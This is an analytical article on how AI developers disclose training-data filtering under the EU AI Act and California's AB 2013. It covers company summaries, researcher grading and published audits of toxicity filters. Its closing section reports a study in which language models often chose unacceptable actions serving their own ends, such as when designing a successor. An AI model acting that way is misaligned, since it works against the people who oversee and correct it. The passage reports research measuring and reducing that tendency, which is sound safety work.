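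Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter version. Under Annex XII, it must cover "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", subject to the protection of trade secrets. A business worried about how a model handles dialect could at least cite this requirement when asking its supplier about filtering.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from writing either of these documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They must still publish the summary, which barely covers filtering, so the Act may not require them to describe a filter for lawful content to anyone. Apertus's developers described theirs in a technical report, but other open-source developers could publish only the model and the summary.

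### California asks about cleaning and its purpose

California's disclosure requirement on filtering is broader than the EU template's. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces Assembly Bill 2013 as enacted in September 2024. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post documentation of their training data on their websites. The first deadline was January 1, 2026, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and some defence systems.

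One of its twelve items is whether the developer did "any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", including the intended purpose. Deleting lawful insults is a modification, so a developer that did so has to disclose that it cleaned the data and why, but not how or what it removed. "We cleaned the data to improve quality and safety" would probably be enough. The number of data points can be given in general ranges, so this summary doesn't provide a removal rate either.

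The law requires only a "high-level summary", a term it doesn't define, as Conventus Law observes. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced a stricter "description of each dataset" with this wording. Some developers may therefore write one summary for all their data, and a reader then couldn't tell whether the cleaning applied to web pages, books or users' conversations. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* adds that the law has no enforcement provision of its own. The state's attorney general would have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

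The table compares these duties with the minimal filter record. "None" means that the law doesn't specifically require the information.

| Field | EU public summary | EU documentation for regulators | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Implied, for illegal content only | Rationale for key design choices | Purpose of any cleaning |
| Tool and version | General description, for illegal content only | Filtering methods, no version | None |
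| Label source, threshold, order | None | None | None |
| Removal rate | None | None | None |
| Measured errors | None | Methods for detecting biases, but not error rates | None |
| Removed text | None | None | None |

### The challenge to California's law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint and argued that training datasets are valuable because they aren't public. It also argued that forced disclosure takes its property without compensation.

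In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to suspend the law while the case continues. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but a preliminary injunction requires showing that a win is likely. The main problem was that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry instead of showing what was distinctive about its own data. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their disclosures without going to court. This counts against xAI's claim of serious harm, although the law is so loose that a developer can comply while revealing very little.

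xAI appealed. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in *Knight Institute's xAI v. Bonta (2026)* arguing that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems. At a hearing on November 18, 2026, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether California can enforce the law against xAI while the case continues, so a win for the company wouldn't by itself strike the law down.

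### Did the Commission protect too much?

The Commission accepted much of the same trade-secret argument when it wrote the EU template. Its notice describes a balance in which providers must disclose specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. The Commission designed the template to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models".

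The decision not to require classifier thresholds in the summary is hard to fault. Recital 107 steers the summary away from technical detail, and it is difficult to think of a legal right that someone would need a threshold to enforce. The Commission would also have had little evidence that filtering lawful text changes how a model treats people.

The case for leaving out removal rates is weaker. The notice says that summaries should help businesses assess the diversity of the data, so that they can protect non-discrimination and cultural diversity, and help researchers evaluate a model's risks. A list of sources doesn't serve either purpose well if a filter has removed half the text in one language. Removal rates by language would reveal at least that kind of imbalance. They are not especially technical and, unlike rates by source, wouldn't reveal where a company got its text.

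Outside critics have mostly had other concerns. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe "significant shortcomings in the template" but still consider the duty to publish a summary the best chance so far of seeing what goes into the leading models. They are more worried about large companies that publish no summary at all.

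The Commission could add a field for removal rates without new legislation, because the Act leaves the template to the AI Office and the notice provides for further reviews. Requiring thresholds or error rates would be harder to reconcile with Recital 107.

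## How developers have filled in the EU summary

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, 2026, the day before the model reached the EU market. In it, the company describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and it uses similar phrases for images, audio, video and crawled web pages. The company doesn't explain what "safety" covers, so the filter could have targeted insults, instructions for making weapons, or only illegal material.

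OpenAI names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't describe in that field how it chose which pages to keep. In the same field, it mentions safety filtering only for its other public datasets. It wrote "N/A" in the optional section 3.3, where it could have described a filter for lawful text.

### What "may include" leaves undecided

OpenAI's answer in section 3.2, the mandatory field on illegal content, has two sentences. In the first, the company states that it applies measures intended to keep out or remove content that is illegal under EU law. In the second, it writes that these "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". (Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.)

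OpenAI states in the first sentence that it did something, but in the second it doesn't commit to any particular measure. It could have used one or more of the four, or a measure that isn't on the list. The choice matters because these methods make different mistakes. Hash-matching should remove very little lawful material, since it looks for copies of known files, but keyword rules could remove news about terrorism or advice for survivors of abuse. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used the same measures on web pages, private datasets and users' conversations.

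Perhaps OpenAI chose the word "may" so that the summary would stay true if its methods changed, since the summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". But the field then describes what the company might do in general, and a reader can't tell what it did to one model's training data.

Section 3.2 is word for word the same in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), dated July 29. OpenAI revised other fields between the two summaries, including the start of the period covered by its crawled data, which moved from about 2018 to about March 2013. The filters may have stayed the same, or OpenAI may have changed them and reused the paragraph.

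OpenAI was more specific when it had no legal duty to publish a summary. In the o3 system card, it named its Moderation API, which appears in neither of these summaries. The only filtering resource OpenAI names under the EU requirement is for copyright. It is a US government list of markets notorious for piracy, which OpenAI uses as a signal when deciding which websites to exclude. Anyone can look up that list, so developers can name a specific tool in the summary.

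### The same field in other companies' summaries

The table covers section 3.2 of six companies' summaries. None of the six names a specific classifier, word list or other tool, or gives a threshold or removal rate.

| Company and model | Measures described | Does the company state that it used them? | Specific tool, threshold or removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Automated filtering, keyword rules, hash-matching, classifiers | Only that it "may" have | None |
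| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Filtering, scoring, moderation, blocking | Yes | None |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | Safety filtering; removal of pornographic, violent or illegal content | Yes for "safety filtering", "may" for the rest | None |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Cleaning, filtering, summarization, ratings; "proactive measures" | Yes | None |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | Filtering, keyword rules, classifiers | Yes | None |
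| Mistral AI, Ministral 3 8B | Proprietary filters, deduplication, safety classifiers; earlier screening of public datasets | Yes | None |

Anthropic writes in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that it removes illegal content with measures "such as active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". "Scoring" may mean a classifier with a threshold, and "blocking" may refer to web addresses, but both are guesses. Anthropic doesn't mention a filter for weapons information like the one it tested in 2025, but much of that information is lawful and so falls outside section 3.2.

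Google gives the most information about lawful content. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), its process "may involve" removing content that is "pornographic, violent, or violative of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) laws". Most pornography and most writing about violence is legal, so Google went beyond what section 3.2 asks for, but it isn't clear whether Google removed either. The summary covers Gemini 3 Pro and seven other named models, including some for images. A company might well want stricter rules on pornography for an image model than for a text model, but Google covers all eight models in a single paragraph, so readers can't tell whether it had such rules.

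Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings" as ways the company curated its data. Summarization presumably rewrites text instead of removing it. On illegal content, Meta mentions only "proactive measures". This is still slightly more disclosure than for Llama 4, where Meta disclosed nothing about filtering.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), Mistral AI says it starts with public datasets that have already been through "blacklisting, robots.txt, and automated classification", then applies "proprietary filters, deduplication, and safety classifiers". Two of these six measures don't detect illegal content. Robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and deduplication leaves one copy of an illegal document in place. Mistral gives July 31, 2025 as the summary's last update,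 which is odd because the summary includes a release date of December 2, 2025 for the model.

xAI is the most direct about what it did. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) states that its measures "include filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers", without a "may". However, the company used the same paragraph in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026). That model learned from more than a million hours of audio, where keyword rules could only work on transcripts or other accompanying text.

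The company, now called SpacexAI, updated the Grok 4.5 summary in August to cover Grok 4.6. The new version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), adds that the company's other public datasets go through "quality filtering, deduplication, and safety filtering before training". OpenAI had used exactly the same words for GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. One company may have copied the other, or both may have used a common source. Pushkarna and colleagues found that copying finished data cards spread errors, and a borrowed sentence would likewise be weak evidence of what SpacexAI did to its own data.

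DeepSeek's public description of its filtering has become less specific since R1. In the V4 model card, which is separate from the model's EU summary, DeepSeek (2026) writes that it uses "technical methods to acquire and filter" public data. It describes removing personal information, such as credit card numbers, but doesn't repeat the list of hate speech, pornography and violence that it gave for R1.

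### How researchers grade the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries it finds. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the scoring framework, which has 242 questions called metrics. An evaluator gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies the points by a weight from 1 to 25 based on how important the information is. Questions that don't apply to a model don't count.

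Each summary gets two percentage scores, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency measures how well the provider supplied the required information, and combines scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness measures whether people could act on the information, for example to enforce their copyright, and combines scores for accessibility and comprehension. A score of at least 95% earns an A+, 90% an A, 80% a B+, 75% a B, 60% a C+, 50% a C, 40% a D+ and 25% a D, and a score below 25% earns an F.

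Only 17 of the 242 questions concern data processing, and only four of those concern the removal of illegal content:

- Does the provider describe any measures?
- Is the description easy to understand?
- Is it accurate?
- Is everything in the field pertinent, with nothing about data selection?

Each question is worth 15 points, and none covers the filtering tool, its threshold or its removal rate. For the question about accuracy, Blankvoort and colleagues assume that the information is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so they don't check the filter itself.

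### GPT-5.5's marks for data processing

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI 90% for transparency and 57.14% for usefulness in the data-processing section. It doesn't publish the mark for each question, but the points below follow from the published weights and reproduce every percentage in the row.

| Measure | Points available | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 18 | 18 | 100% |
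| Completeness | 18 | 10.5 | 58.33% |
| Consistency | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Correctness | 36 | 36 | 100% |
| **Transparency** | **75** | **67.5** | **90%** |
| Accessibility | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| Comprehension | 69 | 33 | 47.83% |
| **Usefulness** | **84** | **48** | **57.14%** |

OpenAI lost 7.5 points for completeness, half the marks available for describing its measures against illegal content. The evaluators said they deducted the points because of the phrase "may include". OpenAI also lost 36 points for comprehension because it didn't explain how it handles datasets with opt-outs or how it keeps up with requests from people exercising their rights. That deduction was unrelated to content filtering.

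On the lab's scale, 90% is an A, or "Highly Satisfactory". OpenAI reached that level without committing to any filtering method. If "may" was the only problem, deleting the word would raise the score to 100%, even though the summary would still not give a tool, a threshold or a removal rate.

The hedged wording may not have been the only problem, though. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that Anthropic received the same scores in every column of this row, although it states its measures as fact. The evaluators don't explain why Anthropic also lost marks for completeness, but they may have found words like "scoring" and "blocking" too vague. The scores don't distinguish between a company that lists four fairly clear methods it may have used and one that lists four vague methods it did use.

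A provider would gain almost nothing from publishing a complete filter record. If OpenAI added one for a toxicity filter to section 3.3, its transparency score would rise from 90% to 90.4% at most, because the three questions about that section are worth one point each. If it put the record in section 3.2 instead, it could lose all 15 points for pertinence, which would lower its usefulness score from 57% to 39%.

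The AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta 48.21% for usefulness in the same section, which means it received half marks for pertinence. The evaluators don't explain the mark, but the most likely reason is that Meta mentioned general curation in a field about illegal content.

The researchers grade summaries against the template, which tells providers to leave data selection out of section 3.2, and they care mostly about whether people can exercise their legal rights. Their grades are a reasonable guide to how well a provider followed the template, but they don't measure how well it documented its filters.

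### Grades for whole summaries

The grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* range from A+ to F. Pleias 1.0 comes from the French company Pleias, and SmolLM3 is a small model from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Phi-4 is a small model from Microsoft.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
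| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Ministral 3 8B | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

The gap between Apertus and the frontier models probably has more to do with data sources than with filtering, because most of the summary's questions are about sources. A developer that publishes its data can name every dataset without revealing anything that isn't already public.

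Poor descriptions of sources also make filters harder to study. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, published on August 7, 2026, criticizes most providers for mentioning well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without specifying the version. It also reports that no provider listed the websites it had crawled, although the template requires this. As with Llama 3.1, outsiders couldn't rerun a filter on the same data even if they had the filter.

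In the same article, the researchers criticise Microsoft for writing that it "may use" a filter for illegal content, and call such wording "dangerously incomplete and misleading" from a legal standpoint. This judgement is much harsher than the half marks OpenAI received for a similar phrase.

### How many summaries exist

Providers were slow to start. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 line or Mistral's latest models, all released after the duty began. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed the five summaries that they could find by January 12, 2026. The numbers rose quickly after that:

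| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Summaries judged missing |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | 5 | No count |
| August 7 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December | 80 | 46 |

The researchers found about twice as many summaries in December as in August, but the share of expected summaries they found hardly changed, from 66% (39 of 59) to 63% (80 of 126). The December share may be too high, because some of the 80 are for older models, such as Microsoft's Phi-1, whose summaries aren't due until August 2027.

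"Missing" here means that the researchers found no summary after searching the web, providers' legal pages, model cards and technical reports. However, they describe the summaries as very hard to find. OpenAI, for instance, linked to its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act instead of from each model's documentation.

Some entries also depend on which models a summary covers. The December list of missing summaries includes one for "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite", yet Google says its Gemini 3 Pro summary also covers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers object to such broad summaries because they can hide differences in how a company trained each model.

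The list probably omits other models that belong on it. In August the researchers named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among the Chinese companies that had recently released models without publishing summaries, but none of the four is on the December list. IBM is on the list, with four models, despite having the highest score in the history of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can evidently disclose a great deal about its training data without doing so in the form EU law requires.

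### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's known inquiries, including its formal requests in August, have focused on whether summaries exist. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the duty.

In August the researchers had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December they had also found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. These companies may have responded to the requests or to the start of enforcement.

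Rules are harder to enforce against vague answers than against missing documents. WilmerHale notes that the AI Office can order corrective measures, so it could in principle ask OpenAI to replace "may include" with a list of what it did. But the template asks only for a "general description", and OpenAI could argue that it provided one.

In *Recommendations*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suggest, among other things, a central website for all the summaries and a guide to the information each field should contain. The website would settle most disputes about which summaries are missing. The guide could do more to improve reporting on filtering if it included an instruction for providers to list the measures they used for the model in question. It still wouldn't cover the filtering of lawful text unless the Commission also changed the information requested in section 3.2.

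## How to audit a filter when the data and code are public

Outsiders can't test whether a phrase like "filtered for quality and safety" is accurate when a company keeps its data secret. With open corpora such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb, they can rerun the filter and read what it removed. The steps, in order, are:

1. Obtain the text as it stood immediately before the filter.
2. Run the published filter at its stated threshold and on the stated unit of text.
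3. Check that the removal rate matches the published one, and explain any difference before going on.
4. Compare removal rates across groups of people and across viewpoints.
5. Have people judge a random sample of the removed text and another of the kept text.
6. Train small models with and without the filter and compare how they behave.

An auditor who skips the third step, rerunning the filter, could spend months studying a filter that wasn't used to build the dataset. With Dolma, for example, a rerun should show which of the three published removal rates is right. Few audits reach the last step, because training even a small model usually costs far more than the rest of the work.

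### C4 before and after its word list

The model for this kind of audit is still the one that Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) describe in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. C4's makers had published scripts for rebuilding the corpus from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge and colleagues put three versions online for anyone to download:

| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
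|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

C4's makers didn't state a removal rate for the word list, but the last two rows imply that it removed 7.6% of documents and 21% of tokens. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for those that stayed. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, so the filter disproportionately removes long documents, whatever their subject.

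The choice of starting text affects the result. An auditor who compared the finished corpus with the uncleaned pages would find about 735 million documents missing, but the word list removed only 30 million of them. The rest failed other rules, such as those on length, punctuation and language.

To find out what the removed pages were about, Dodge and colleagues sampled 100,000 at random and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

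### Whose English the word list removed

Dodge and colleagues thought working out who wrote each page was infeasible and ethically questionable, so they estimated each page's dialect instead. They used a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and US census data on race.

| Most likely dialect | Documents that the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
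| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

These large differences are the main reason C4's word list has such a bad reputation. But the list explains only part of why the corpus has so little African American English. Documents in that dialect make up 0.07% of the finished C4. If the filter removed 42% of them, they were only about 0.11% of the corpus before it ran. Most of the scarcity must come from the earlier filters, from what Common Crawl collects, or from the dialect model's failure to recognise the dialect on web pages.

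The figures are also inconsistent. The group rates should average out to the overall rate of 7.6%, but nearly all the documents are in the two groups with rates of 6.2% and 7.2%, so the average is about 6.3%. That leaves some five million removed documents unexplained, perhaps because the dialect model couldn't score some pages. An auditor should notice this gap, although it is much too small to account for the difference between 42% and 6.2%.

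Measuring a filter's effect on a rare group also takes a larger sample than auditors might expect. A random sample of 100,000 documents from before the word-list filter was applied would include only about 110 in African American English, so an estimated removal rate of 42% could be off by nine percentage points either way.

Dodge and colleagues then looked at words for identities and found that pages mentioning sexual orientations were the most likely to be removed. They read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% and 36% respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual, including some that discussed same-sex marriage. The filter therefore removed some pages it should have kept, but it worked as its makers intended on most of the sample. Dodge and colleagues nevertheless recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

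### One word list and a ratio of 1.6

Stranisci and colleagues ran a newer audit in 2026 that covered more filters. They took about 100,000 English documents from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, split them into sentences and picked out those that mention people's gender or origin. They then ran four pretraining filters: C4's word list, Hatebase's list of slurs, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained partly on posts from banned Reddit forums. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it.

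| System | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 1.6 |
| Hatebase slur list | 3.5% | 5.7% | 0.6 |
| Dolma's classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 0.9 |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | About 1 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 38.1% | 21.5% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 48.1% | 33.0% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 68.3% | 43.6% | 1.6 |

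C4's word list flagged mentions of transgender people about 1.6 times as often as mentions of cisgender people (76.8 ÷ 48.5). Stranisci and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups are over-flagged across systems. This is true of the guardrails, but C4's list is the only one of the four pretraining filters that over-flagged transgender people. Dolma's classifier flagged them slightly less often than cisgender people.

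According to the description of the method, the rates come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the first row doesn't show that C4's filter removes three quarters of web text about transgender people. In a sample like that, a rate mostly reflects which filter did the flagging. In the invented figures below, the word list treats both groups identically, yet the resulting percentages match the published ones.

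| | Transgender | Cisgender |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The word list flags | 500 | 500 |
| Only another filter flags | 151 | 531 |
| At least one filter flags | 651 | 1,031 |
| Word list's share of flagged sentences | 76.8% | 48.5% |

The real difference could equally be larger than 1.6. Nobody can tell without the rates for all sentences, flagged or not.

The sample also includes some sentences that passed all four filters, and the paper doesn't explain how they got in. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' flag rates for any group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%. I think the safest reading is that the sample contains far more flagged text than the web does, by an unknown amount.

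The regional figures require the same caution. C4's word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central America, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A rate so close to 100% suggests that many of the sentences came from near-copies of a few pages, such as adult adverts that name a country. The method as described doesn't include deduplication. Reading 50 of the sentences would probably show whether they did come from near-copies.

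### The same filters on ordinary sentences

An earlier benchmark, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, avoids the problem of the pre-selected sample. Stranisci and Hardmeier drew five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of people they could find in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They then ran seven filters on every sentence or document that contained one of these mentions. The paper uses "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

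| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase slur list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
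| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

On ordinary text, C4's word list removes a few percent of mentions rather than half. It removes almost twice as many mentions of women as of men, and Dolma's classifier removes two to three times as many mentions of women as of men. In the 2026 audit, the same classifier flagged women only slightly more often than men (25.5% against 23.5%). The two audits identified women in slightly different ways, but the choice of sample probably accounts for much of the difference in results.

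There is no real gap to explain for Perspective, which removed about six of the roughly 5,300 mentions of post-colonial women in each sample (0.11%).

The filters remove mentions of women at a higher rate partly because of the subject of the pages, so the gap alone doesn't show that they misjudge text about women. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked up the occupations of the people whose mentions were removed, and the most common one among Western women was pornographic actor. To isolate bias, an auditor would compare text on the same subject, such as film reviews or political news, or only text that readers had judged harmless.

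The benchmark also tests whether a quality filter can replace a toxicity filter. The classifier trained to favor Wikipedia-like text kept 85% of all sentences but 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both made the remaining text slightly more toxic. The educational classifier behind Apertus's exemptions was trained on different examples and may work better, but the exemptions are worth testing.

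### Political and religious viewpoints

Few studies directly measure which political or religious opinions toxicity filters remove. Dodge and colleagues come closest, finding that C4's word list removed clusters of legal and political documents, some of them about same-sex marriage. They didn't count how many of those documents took each side of the argument. Stranisci and colleagues leave political belief and religion to future work.

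Human annotators marked 54 sentences as worth keeping for the political viewpoint they express. The published example accuses the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but none of the four pretraining filters did, so it isn't an example of filters removing an opinion from training data.

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples from several finished corpora. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in Dolma 3, 2.3 to 1 in RefinedWeb and 2.6 to 1 in the Pile, an older corpus of mixed sources. The corpora all leaned the same way on each of the eight policy issues tested, though more strongly on some issues than others. The researchers infer that curation has little effect on a corpus's political direction. That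 may be right, but they compared finished corpora with different sources and ages, and a filter could remove right-leaning and left-leaning text at different rates without changing the direction.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) comes closer to measuring exclusion. It examines how websites' instructions to crawlers vary with the sites' political leaning, and how a larger share of hyperpartisan text might affect FineWeb. But here website owners, not a content filter, decide what to withhold.

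For religion, the best evidence concerns quality and language filters. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites and used the owners' self-descriptions to compare ten such filters. When they kept only the 10% of pages that most resembled Wikipedia by one measure, 19% of the pages from sites about God and church survived. When they kept the 10% that a common language classifier rated most clearly English, 32% of the pages by people who called themselves Christian survived. These filters favoured some religious writing, apparently by accident, and few people would look for such an effect in the description of a language filter.

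The missing study of politics would not be hard to do. A researcher could take a classifier like the one Ceron and colleagues built and run it on 100,000 documents that C4's word list removed and 100,000 that it kept. At the rates they found, each sample would contain about 5,000 political documents. The researcher would have to correct for the classifier's bias, since on news articles it recognised 75% of right-leaning texts but only 59% of left-leaning ones.

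### Asking people what they would keep

Stranisci and colleagues asked two annotators to decide whether to remove each of 500 sentences. The annotators could also describe the harm of keeping or removing a sentence. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged.

Some of the cases are persuasive. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence explaining how doctors examine warts, and an annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose useful information. But the evidence for the headline figure of 88.5% is weak.

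Both annotators were undergraduate linguistics students on an internship with the research team. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both kept most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. Their written reasons show how hard the task was. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible. Both groups included adverts.

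The choice of sentences matters more. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra cases on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. This helps find interesting mistakes but gives a poor estimate of how many there are. Suppose the systems agree on 80% of the text a filter flags, and people would keep 40% of that text and 95% of the rest. People would then keep 51% of all the flagged text, but 89.5% of a sample in which nine out of ten sentences are disagreements.

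If a sample over-represents some types of sentence, auditors can weight each type by its true share when they calculate the average, or they can draw a simple random sample instead. With 400 random documents, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. Readers should see removed and kept text mixed together, without knowing which is which. They should also judge the text in the unit that the filter removes, because a sentence that looks harmless may come from an abusive page, or vice versa.

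### Training models with and without the filter

These checks don't show whether the missing text changes a model. For a long time, the main evidence on that came from Longpre and colleagues, who trained 28 small models. Removing the 8% of documents that Perspective scored as least toxic improved question answering by 1.7% on average, whereas removing the most toxic 5% made it 0.7% worse. Models trained without the least toxic documents were also the best at recognising toxic text. The losses from ordinary toxicity filtering therefore can't be due only to having less data.

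The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the models' output, so the fall in toxic output partly shows that the models learned to avoid what Perspective flags. They couldn't release the models or the code, so nobody else can check for effects on attitudes or values.

More recent studies test whether the effects of pretraining data survive post-training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on different proportions of clean and toxic text. The models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but it was easier to remove afterwards with techniques such as adjusting the model's internal signals as it writes, apparently because these models had a clearer internal representation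 of toxicity. By that reasoning, heavy filtering could make a model harder to correct.

Whether a filter removes tokens, sentences or whole documents may also matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed a subject such as medicine from the training data, then trained the models to refuse questions about it. The refusal training worked better when the filter had removed individual tokens than when it had removed whole documents. Rathi and Radford expect toxicity to behave differently, because filtered text still contains most of the words used in insults, only in other contexts. Their result therefore doesn't show that Dolma's deletion of sentences is better than C4's deletion of pages, but it is a reason to compare them.

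*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a content filter can change something like values. The researchers tested whether models learn to misbehave from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. They used a word list to flag text about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and this flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. They replaced those documents with repeats of others so that the filtered and unfiltered models saw the same amount of text. They also trained two models on unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

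Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and answered 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation, such as designing a successor, and offered one acceptable action and one unacceptable action that served the AI's own ends. The table shows how often the models chose the unacceptable action before any post-training. None of the artificial documents covered the situations in the textbook questions.

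| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The filter reduced bad choices by 14 percentage points on one set of questions and 18 on the other, with almost no loss of general ability. But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The filtered model also did worse than the unfiltered one on a test for traits such as narcissism, where its answers were closer to random guessing. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave.

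They then gave all four models the same post-training, based on the recipe for Olmo 3. The differences shrank but didn't disappear. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the unfiltered one, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that models can be easier to correct when they have been trained on more of what they should avoid.

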